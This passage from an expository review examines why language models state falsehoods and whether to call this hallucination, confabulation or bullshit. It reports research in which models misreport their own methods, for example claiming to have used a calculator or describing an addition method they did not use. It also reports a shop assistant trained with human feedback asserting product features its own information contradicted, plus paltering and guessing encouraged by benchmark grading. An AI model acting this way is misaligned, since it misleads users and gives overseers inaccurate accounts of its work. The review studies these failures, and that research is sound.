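Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding patterns about twice as large as the activations they were changing. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong interventions, and even then activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. A large enough change may affect refusals through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use.

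Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this possibility on the same Gemma latents. They confirmed that the latents distinguish known from unknown names and that strong steering with the unknown-name latent makes the model decline to answer. They then used only values that the latents take on real questions, copying the latent's value from each question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one. They divided the resulting change in refusals by the natural difference in refusals between the two kinds of question.

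Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown names and 10% of questions about known ones. If copying the latent's value raises the 10% to 60%, the score is 1, and the latent alone can produce the whole difference. If copying raises it only to 12%, the score is 2/50, or 0.04. Che and Li found that both published latents transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference. As a control, they ran the test on a pattern for a different type of refusal and detected an effect, so the test can find one when it exists.

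They also tried a broader pattern, the average difference between the model's activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding this pattern at natural strength strongly affected refusals, but removing it had a weak effect. In Gemma, removing it had a larger effect than adding it. A weak effect from removal does not prove that a model does not use the pattern, because other parts of the model may carry the same information. These results suggest that the models distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, but that the published latents account for little of their normal refusal behavior. Che and Li cite two other audits from 2026 with similar results. In one, the pattern that detected invented names differed from the pattern that steered refusals. In the other, steering a single feature in a Qwen model did not make its confidence match its accuracy any better.

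In some models, researchers can read the signal easily, but it has almost no visible effect on the answers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four versions of the Polish model Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on questions about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A third of the names were famous, a third real but obscure, and a third invented. Before the model began its answer, measures of how widely activity spread across its units separated famous names from invented ones with AUROC scores of 0.95 to 1.00, and separated famous names from real but obscure ones equally well.

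Yet among 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, Brzezinka found only two refusals and one hedged reply. This is close to what one would expect from "bullshit", since the model had information that should have prompted doubt but its answers did not reflect it. But that information was about how familiar a name was, and training may never have linked it to whether the model should answer. Post-training may have made that link in other models, so the result should not be generalised beyond Bielik.

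The study also shows that a model can recognize a person's name while knowing little about them. Even the smallest model separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet under a strict standard, it answered correctly in all five attempts for none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest model did so for 19. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6 for the smallest model and 33 for the largest.

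### Errors that look like knowledge

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, the unknown names were ones the model got consistently wrong. But models also make many errors about people they have a lot of information about. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated the two cases, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To test how much an answer depended on the name in the question, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the point where the model produces its answer. They called a wrong answer "associated" if it depended on the name at least as strongly as correct answers do on average. An example would be the answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that appears very often with his name in the training text. They called an error "unassociated" if the name had little influence, as when a model guesses that an unknown woman was born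 in Portland.

For Llama, methods that look for signs of error scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on unassociated errors but only between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated ones, where 0.5 is chance. Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong while keeping its correct answers. It learned to decline 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones. They conclude that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is true.

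This evidence makes "confabulation" an awkward term. The word fits best when the model lacks the fact, as it probably does for the soil chemist, but in that case the model has a usable signal that the fact is missing, and training can get it to act on that signal. The signal is weak when the model connects Obama with Chicago, but then there is no gap in its knowledge to fill. The error is more like that of a person who assumes Obama comes from the city where he made his career, which most people would call a mistake.

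Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors in this experiment, but about 29% for the most popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia visits. People probably ask chatbots about well-known subjects more often than obscure ones, so the share in everyday use may be closer to 29%.

Internal signals also worked best on the errors that Kim and colleagues call confabulations, but those need not coincide with unassociated errors.

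### Signals about the answer itself

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that an answer was true, rather than that a name was familiar. They trained probes on four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families, using ten datasets that covered trivia, common sense, mathematics and other tasks. The signal was strongest at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions put to Mistral's chat version, a probe using the activations at these words scored 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe using those at the end of the response. The best score from the model's token probabilities was 0.75.

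They then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. For some types of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The gains were large when the model mostly gave one wrong answer and only occasionally the right one, and when right and wrong answers were about equally common. Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring truth. They use "hallucination" for every kind of error, and note that "confabulation" and "fabrication" attribute a possible intention to the model.

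A wrong answer from a model whose activations favour the right one is not necessarily a lie. A liar steers away from the truth, whereas these models also gave the right answer some of the time. The experiment also does not show that the model itself compares its possible answers. The probe compared the 30 answers, after researchers had trained it on answers they had marked right or wrong.

The probes transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on trivia worked fairly well on other factual questions, but on tasks that need different skills, probes rarely did better than token probabilities alone. Orgad and colleagues infer that the models have several truth-related signals, each tied to particular skills, rather than one universal signal.

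*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on versions containing "not". In some early layers, the probes got the negated statements almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. A probe that only detected that "Paris" and "France" go together would behave this way, because they go together just as well in "Paris is not in France". Probes from the middle layers handled negation better. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that general and specialised truth signals coexist. It also cites a finding that when researchers explicitly tell a model to deceive, probes track what the model has been told to say rather than what is true.

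### Why a signal is not yet a belief

Someone who believes that the soil chemist was born in 1958 will normally say so when asked. She will also use the year to work out the chemist's age, and change her mind if the birth certificate shows a different year. To show that a model has a comparable belief, researchers would have to find a signal that affects its answers, inferences and revisions in similar ways, not just one that correlates with right answers. They would also need to separate truth from properties that usually accompany it, such as familiarity and agreement with popular opinion. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the general point that identifying what a probe measures requires cases in which the possible targets differ. A popular myth is one such case, because a signal for truth should classify it as false and a signal for common opinion should not.

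The signals within one model can also conflict. *Not One Belief* describes an experiment in which models answered a question, stated their confidence and later decided whether to give the answer to a user. Their stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while suitably adjusted token probabilities did track correctness. It is therefore not obvious which signal to call the model's belief.

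Concern for truth requires more than belief, since Frankfurt's bullshitter may have many beliefs and still not let them govern what he says. If a chatbot reliably declined to answer whenever it lacked a fact, its answers would be sensitive to missing information. But that would not show that it cared about truth, just as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without caring about fires. The evidence from inside models therefore weakens the premise that they are indifferent to truth by nature, but does not establish that they care about it.

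### False explanations of a model's own reasoning

"Confabulation" can also mean giving a false account of why one did something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right but gave other reasons for their choice, and almost all denied that position had mattered. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They may instead base their explanations on the context and on general beliefs about how people decide. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests that language models may do something with the same structure.

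Lindsey and colleagues found an example in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features gives a rough sum, near 92, while another gives the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got this answer, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that Haiku had used it.

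Haiku's explanation, like the shoppers', describes how such a result usually comes about. Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it separately acquired its method of doing them as training adjusted its parameters. But the shoppers presumably believed their explanations, and there is no comparable reason to think that Haiku did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) draws a similar parallel with split-brain patients, whose language-dominant hemisphere invents reasons for actions that the other hemisphere started, but calls the analogy speculative.

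Anthropic's analysis traced how Haiku produced "95" but not how it produced the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model's explanation comes from a separate computation. This computation may ignore what caused the answer or use that information without mentioning it, and readers cannot tell which from the text alone. Human explanations may not be pure invention either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites a later experiment with a brain-computer interface, in which people's reports of their choices combined internal evidence with outside feedback. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

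Newer models can explain themselves fluently but inaccurately. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could identify a teenager's writing, and examined how they explained their mistakes once they learned the truth. The most self-critical model used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other, yet it was also the most subject to the bias. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement.

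Lindsey and colleagues use "bullshitting", explicitly in Frankfurt's sense, for a different case. When asked for the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers saw no sign of a real calculation, although they could not rule out one that their method missed. They use "motivated reasoning" for what happened when they gave Haiku an answer that they said a person had worked out by hand. Haiku worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate step that would produce it.

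The claim about the calculator is closer to Frankfurt's description than an ordinary wrong answer, because it misrepresents what the speaker was doing. But the analysis provides no evidence of the intention that hard bullshit requires. "Confabulation" in its second sense fits the claim equally well and requires no such intention.

False explanations also need a different remedy from false facts. Giving Haiku a reference book would not make its account of the addition more accurate, because the sum was already right. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates a more direct remedy, training models to describe their internal workings accurately. For now, checking the sum itself is more reliable than trusting the chatbot's account of its method.

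## What training rewards: a mathematical analysis and an experiment

A chatbot can have a usable signal that it lacks a fact and still give an answer. Whether it answers depends partly on which responses scored well when its developers trained and tested it. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech analysed what happens when tests give credit only for right answers, and they call the result "hallucination". A group from Princeton and Berkeley examined what happens when training rewards a model for satisfying users, which they call "bullshit".

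In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an example much like the soil chemist's date of birth. They asked the openly available model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, but they explain it as guessing and bluffing, as students do in exams.

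### Producing valid statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues first ask why a model would make such errors after pretraining, even if its training text contained no mistakes. They compare producing valid statements with recognising them. A model that produced only valid statements could also be used as a good test of validity. So if nobody could build a good test from the same training text, the model must produce some errors.

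To make this exact, imagine a pile of statements. Half come from the error-free training text, and half are false statements picked at random from all the plausible ones. The judge has to sort the pile into valid statements and errors. Any language model can do this job, because it gives every statement a probability. Kalai and colleagues have it accept a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then prove that

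err ≥ 2 × err(judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err(judge) is the share of the pile that the judge sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's output that the judge would accept.

The factor of 2 comes from how the pile is built. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile. The judge wrongly accepts one only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it appears in the model's output at least twice as often as in the pile. If the judge wrongly rejects valid statements, real text contains a lot of material to which the model gives low probability. A calibrated model produces about as much low-probability material as real text contains. Valid statements can account for only a little of the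 model's low-probability output, so most of it is false.

When the training text never mentions a person, a judge can do no better than chance on that person's birthday and is wrong half the time. The formula doubles this error rate to 1, so nearly every such birthday that the model states will be wrong. This agrees with common sense, since a random guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times out of 365. Spelling follows patterns that a judge can learn, so the same formula allows the rate of spelling mistakes to be very low. This is one reason why a model can state an invented date of birth in perfect English.

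The argument works only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining makes it small. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to real text. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling that probability would reduce the penalty, so training would tend to rescale it.

A badly calibrated model can have an error rate below the bound. For example, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues also describe a program that uses a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, though they accept it for base models, which have had only pretraining.

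### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a base model will hallucinate about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the number of facts that appear only once in a text to estimate how many the text leaves out. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about a fifth. In the same way, if many people's birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that even if an idealised model memorised every birthday it had seen and guessed only the missing ones, its error rate would still be close to the share of facts that appear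 once.

The full version of the bound subtracts several corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, which is 364 for birthdays. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. If sr is 20% and calibration is perfect, the bound gives an error rate of at least 18% for 100 million examples, but only about 8% for one million, and it gives no information for 10,000. The simple version is therefore a good approximation only for very large training sets.

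It also rests on strong assumptions. Each right answer must be random and independent of the others, so that nothing else about a person helps to predict it. That is nearly true of birthdays but much less true of birthplaces, because a name often suggests a country. The training text must contain no errors, and its questions must have the same distribution as the users' questions. Kalai and colleagues admit that the last assumption is unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. But people who mostly ask about famous subjects, such as Einstein, will see fewer errors.

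"Fact" also has a narrower meaning here than usual. *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical paper that builds on a 2024 version of the theory by Kalai and Vempala, explains that this version defines a fact as whatever the source of the training documents can contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper avoids this by starting from a set of errors and assuming that the training text contains none of them. Its proof therefore doesn't cover popular myths that the model has learned from its training text, which Kalai and colleagues treat separately as "garbage in, garbage out".

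Some of their examples of hallucination involve no missing fact. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing first, spells the word out and counts one D. "Confabulation" fits the invented birthday reasonably well but not the miscounted letters.

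### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues think this works less well than it should because of how researchers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

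"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards in mid-2025, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers to real users' questions from 1 to 10. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful response and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some hallucinations, so a model may score higher by making something up than by admitting it doesn't know.

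Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance that an answer is right is p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60% confident can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from a guess, so it should decline. Under ordinary grading the same guess is worth +0.6.

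| Chance of being right | Ordinary grading | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues also propose that each question should state the penalty and that the benchmarks developers already care about should adopt such penalties. If the instructions don't state how confident a model must be to answer, a cautious model and a bold one will use different thresholds, and nobody can say which is better. No single threshold suits every use, because an invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym.

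### A test on four frontier models

An expanded version of the analysis appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It illustrates the problem by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

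Kalai and colleagues then used SimpleQA to compare the two ways of grading. They added a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answered each question twice and declined to answer if the two answers were inconsistent. This resembles semantic entropy on a small scale, and it would also miss errors that the model repeats. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high leaderboard rank would have left it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the models with the safeguard scored higher at every penalty. With no penalty, the researchers changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

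All four models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have beaten them. Telling a model the penalty for an error therefore isn't enough, at least for models that developers haven't trained under such a rule.

### Does grading explain the problem?

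The mathematics shows that ordinary grading favours guessing, but not how much of the guessing in real chatbots comes from that grading. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in his 2025 talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The later *Nature* experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a safeguard, but the researchers did not train one model under each rule and compare the results.

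Developers also decide what to reward in training, so they don't have to wait for the leaderboards to change. With GPT-5-mini, OpenAI seems to have already accepted slightly lower accuracy in return for fewer errors. If developers can make this trade and often don't, part of the reason may be that customers like confident answers. OpenAI has an interest in the leaderboard explanation, since it spreads responsibility over the whole field, but that doesn't make it wrong, and the survey of benchmarks is easy to check.

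Some evaluators now publish errors separately from accuracy. The *Nature* article mentions a recent "net score", which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%. The hallucination rate is presumably a share of the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, since the two figures for GPT-5.5 add up to more than 100%. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all the questions wrong and declined about 6%. Accuracy alone wouldn't show that split. But publishing errors separately is less than Kalai and colleagues asked for, because a developer can still advertise only the accuracy figure.

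### The right word for a trained guesser

Bergstrom and Ogbunu object to "hallucination" because it implies a malfunction. If Kalai and colleagues are right that grading encourages models to guess, this objection applies to those guesses, because the model is doing what earned it points.

The comparison with a bluffing student makes "bullshit" seem a better name, but the name fits only half of the behaviour. Ordinary grading rewards only true answers, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be true. A model that learned this strategy perfectly would not be indifferent to truth when choosing between two dates for the soil chemist, because it would pick the more probable one. But it would give a date regardless of whether it had enough evidence for one.

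A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam doesn't deceive the examiner, because both know the rules. But a user who asks a chatbot for a date of birth hasn't agreed to those rules and takes the reply as information. A guess that the chatbot presents as information comes close to soft bullshit. The word "guess" covers both situations and explains the cause better than any of the three metaphors.

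### Training a shop assistant to please

Post-training rewards more than right answers. One kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on people's ratings. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how RLHF affected a simulated shop assistant.

The assistant had a list of features for three products, while the customer could see only the prices. The customer asked for a particular feature, such as a HEPA filter in a vacuum cleaner. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, 3,600 in total. The assistant's list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that the product lacked it, or left this open. They varied the cheapest product because a customer would be most pleased to find the feature there. A separate language model recorded what the assistant claimed. The table gives the share of answers in which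 Llama-3-8b, a small open model, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's list stated | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The results for the older Llama-2-7b were similar. In one example, the list did not show whether the cheapest of three microwave ovens had a quick-start button. Before RLHF, the assistant pointed this out. After RLHF, it said that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

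This is the strongest part of the study because it doesn't depend on a theory about what a model believes. The researchers wrote the list, so they knew what information the assistant had. The last row is also hard to describe as confabulation, since the fact was in the text the assistant was working from. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, it is an intrinsic hallucination, a statement that contradicts its source. But that label doesn't indicate that the false statements became more common when training rewarded satisfaction.

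### The Bullshit Index

In Frankfurt's account, a liar keeps track of the truth, unlike a bullshitter. Liang and colleagues tried to measure this difference. They treat the model as an agent with an "effective belief" (how it internally represents reality) and an "effective intent" (the outcomes it prioritises). They reject Bergstrom and Ogbunu's view that the intent behind machine bullshit belongs to the designers.

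For each statement they need two values. One is p, the probability that the model puts on the statement being true. The other is y, which is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y:

r = (mean p when y = 1 − mean p when y = 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. An index near 0 means the model's claims depend closely on its own estimates, and an index near 1 means they hardly do.

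Suppose three assistants answer questions about the filters of four vacuum cleaners, and all three have the same estimates.

| Vacuum cleaner | Estimated chance that it has the filter | Honest assistant | Lying assistant | Indifferent assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 0.9 | Yes | No | No |
| C | 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.1 | No | Yes | No |
| Correlation r | | +1 | −1 | 0 |
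| Bullshit Index | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the honest assistant, the mean estimate is 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", the standard deviation is 0.4, and half the answers are "yes". So r = 0.8/0.4 × 0.5 = 1. For the consistent liar, the two means are swapped, so r = −1. The index ignores the sign of r, so both score 0. A low index therefore doesn't show that an assistant is honest, and a reader has to check the sign of r as well.

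After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval: 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues add that the model's estimates hadn't deteriorated in the same way as its claims. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

### What the index leaves out

The index measures part of Frankfurt's idea, the missing connection between what a speaker believes and what he says. It doesn't measure the bullshitter's pretence that he is trying to inform, so at most it measures soft bullshit. Evidence of something like an aim has to come from the direction of the errors, which mostly favoured the answer that would please the customer.

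The index is also undefined for a salesman who says "yes" to every question, even though he is close to a perfect bullshitter. He never says "no", so there is no mean for those answers, and a correlation needs variation in both quantities. Llama-3-8b had moved a long way towards this behaviour after RLHF, so the simple percentages in the shop experiment are easier to interpret for it.

A flatterer can also score well by luck. If the answer that pleases each customer happens to be true, his claims will match his estimates perfectly, even though he never cared whether they did.

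The estimate of belief is another weak point. Liang and colleagues asked the model separately whether the product had the feature, with "1" for yes and "2" for no, and calculated p from the probability of the first token. This is a reasonable way to test whether the model can use the information on its list. But when the list didn't contain the answer, the right response was "I don't know", which the question didn't offer as an option. In those cases, p could reflect a guess or a bias toward one of the two digits. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

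They also report very high scores for two larger models, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, on a set of advice scenarios. These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers kept only scenarios in which the assistant's information contained a drawback, such as an investment fund's high risk, and checked whether the assistant disclosed it. The statement about the drawback was therefore always true. If a model's estimates were all close to 1, they would vary little, and their correlation with its claims could be near zero for that reason alone. The correlations in the table also don't match the scores and seem to be ten times too large. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper gives −0.48, which would make the index 0.52.

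### Counting four kinds of bullshit

Besides the index, Liang and colleagues counted four kinds of language. Empty rhetoric is fluent text without substance, such as praise of a car's "style, charm, and adventure". Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. Paltering is using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its risks. An unverified claim is a confident statement without evidence.

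In the shop scenarios, all four became more common after RLHF, with reported increases of 57.8% for paltering, 55.6% for unverified claims, 39.8% for empty rhetoric and 26.8% for weasel words. The same models also produced more of all four on BullshitEval, a new set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant, and on a set of political questions, though these increases were below 10%. Paltering also did nearly twice as much harm to the quality of customers' purchases after RLHF.

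These counts rest on a different idea of bullshit from the index. They are based on the text, as Wyatt, and Gunkel and Coghlan, recommend, whereas the index is based on the relation between the text and the model's estimates. An assistant that only paltered would make only true claims that agreed with its own estimates, so its index could be 0 even though the counts would classify its output as bullshit. A person who palters has to know the truth to avoid revealing it, which makes him more like Frankfurt's liar than Frankfurt's bullshitter.

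People also find these categories hard to apply. Liang and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, to do the counting, and compared its judgements with those of 1,200 human participants on 30 scenarios. The participants hardly agreed with one another, scoring from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's judgements matched the majority's in 70% to 90% of cases. In a second study most people accepted the model's judgements, but they had read its explanations first, which probably influenced them.

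Weasel words are the most doubtful category, because the instructions to the judging model list "might", "could" and "some" as warning signs, and an honest answer about an uncertain matter needs such words. The judging model could mark down a chatbot for saying the soil chemist "might" have been born in 1958, although Kalai and colleagues want to reward that caution.

### How far the result extends

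The comparison before and after RLHF covers only two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, in a setting designed to put honesty and satisfaction in conflict. It shows that training for satisfaction can make a model disregard facts it has been given, but not that RLHF always does so. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The effect of RLHF probably depends on what raters can check and what they are asked to reward.

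Some summaries extend the finding beyond what the experiment tested. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Prioritize User Satisfaction Over Truth, Leading to Systematic Misinformation* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents, applies it to ChatGPT and Gemini. Liang and colleagues tested models from both families for the four kinds of language, but did not compare versions from before and after RLHF. They cite a related 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which points in the same direction but is not a replication of the index.

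When Liang and colleagues told existing models to reason in writing before answering, empty rhetoric and paltering increased, by 20.9% and 11.5% respectively for GPT-4o-mini. That test only changed the instructions given to finished models, but developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward then depends on whether the answer is right, so the pressure that Liang and colleagues describe should be weaker. If the program gives no credit for "I don't know", though, the pressure to guess remains. Replacing approval with automatic checking could therefore reduce bullshit without reducing wrong guesses about facts such as dates.

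### Two ways to change the reward

Kalai and colleagues propose rewarding abstention, while Liang and colleagues propose changing when raters judge an answer. In the latter's method, hindsight simulation, the system simulates what happens after the conversation, and the rater then judges the answer. For example, a customer who hears that the cheapest vacuum cleaner has the right filter is pleased at once, but gives a different rating after unpacking the machine and finding no filter. Liang and colleagues report that this method drastically reduces the misalignment they had found.

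Each remedy suits a different fault. Rewarding abstention works better in the soil chemist example, because the model doesn't know the date and a penalty for wrong answers makes "I don't know" its best reply. Hindsight would help there only if the simulation revealed the mistake, and someone who copies a wrong date onto a form may never discover it. Abstention is the wrong goal in the example of the vacuum cleaner without a filter, because the assistant already has the answer and should pass it on. In that case, the rating has to reflect what the customer received.

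Rewarding abstention can also deprive users of useful answers. At a threshold of 0.9, a model that is right 85% of the time on some kind of question should decline every such question, though many users would rather have the answer with a warning. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, and that a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. Web search doesn't remove the need for the rule, because a search can fail, and ordinary grading still rewards a guess when it does.

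A developer could use both remedies, but they can interfere with each other. If raters mark down "I don't know" as unhelpful, as WildBench's instructions may lead its judge to do, training on their approval will undo the effect of the penalty.

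## Surveys and experiments on people: how the words are used and what they do to readers

Some of the claims in this dispute are about how the words affect readers. Critics say that "hallucination" makes people too forgiving of chatbot companies, and Hicks hoped that "bullshit" would put students off using chatbots. Surveys can show which words people use and which they prefer. To find out how a word affects what people believe or do, researchers have to give different words to different people and compare their beliefs and behavior.

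### What researchers mean and what they would rather say

For *AI Hallucinations* (2024), Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta searched 14 databases for papers published between January 2013 and October 2023 that mentioned hallucination in AI. Of roughly 3,750 records, 333 defined the word for language models or relied on a cited paper's definition. The definitions were inconsistent, even within one field. In machine translation, one paper described hallucinated output as fluent but irrelevant, and another as fluent but inadequate. A translation that drops half a sentence would be a hallucination only by the second description.

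Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of "hallucination" outside computer science from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers in medicine, law and other fields then wrote their own, based on the problems they had encountered. Some proposed other words, including "delusion", "stochastic parroting" (repeating patterns from the training data without understanding them) and "confabulation", but several did not define the new word either. Maleki and colleagues thought "fact fabrication" covered many of the cases without the negative connotations. This is surprising, because Emsley had taken "fabrication" from official definitions of scientific misconduct.

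Many researchers seem to share their preference. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 audit and practitioner survey by Venkit and colleagues in which 40.46% preferred "fabrication". They also cite the audit for a steady decline since 2021 in the share of papers that explicitly define "hallucination". The survey figure shows which word researchers would like to use. A researcher may choose "fabrication" because it doesn't imply perception, while a newspaper reader may take it to mean that the chatbot lied.

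In a more recent audit, Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text that had "hallucination" in the title and appeared at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

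If those answers are typical, researchers mostly agree about the distinction but fail to apply it, possibly because they reuse older datasets and scoring methods that count every wrong answer alike. But 24 authors is a small sample, and people with strong views on definitions may have been more willing to reply. When asked which aspect of hallucination matters most, 19 of the 24 chose the availability of knowledge, meaning whether the model lacks a fact or has it and uses it wrongly. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" to mark this distinction, so a researcher can care about it without using that word.

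Both reviews searched for papers containing the word "hallucination", so they can show how inconsistently researchers use it but not how many have stopped using it.

### How users describe false answers

People who complain about an app have no reason to use technical terms. In *My AI is Lying to Me* (2025), Massenon, Gambo and colleagues collected about three million reviews of 90 AI apps, written between 2022 and 2024. They used keywords to narrow these to about 20,000 that seemed to describe AI errors. Two researchers read 1,000 of those and confirmed that 350 reported what the study calls a hallucination.

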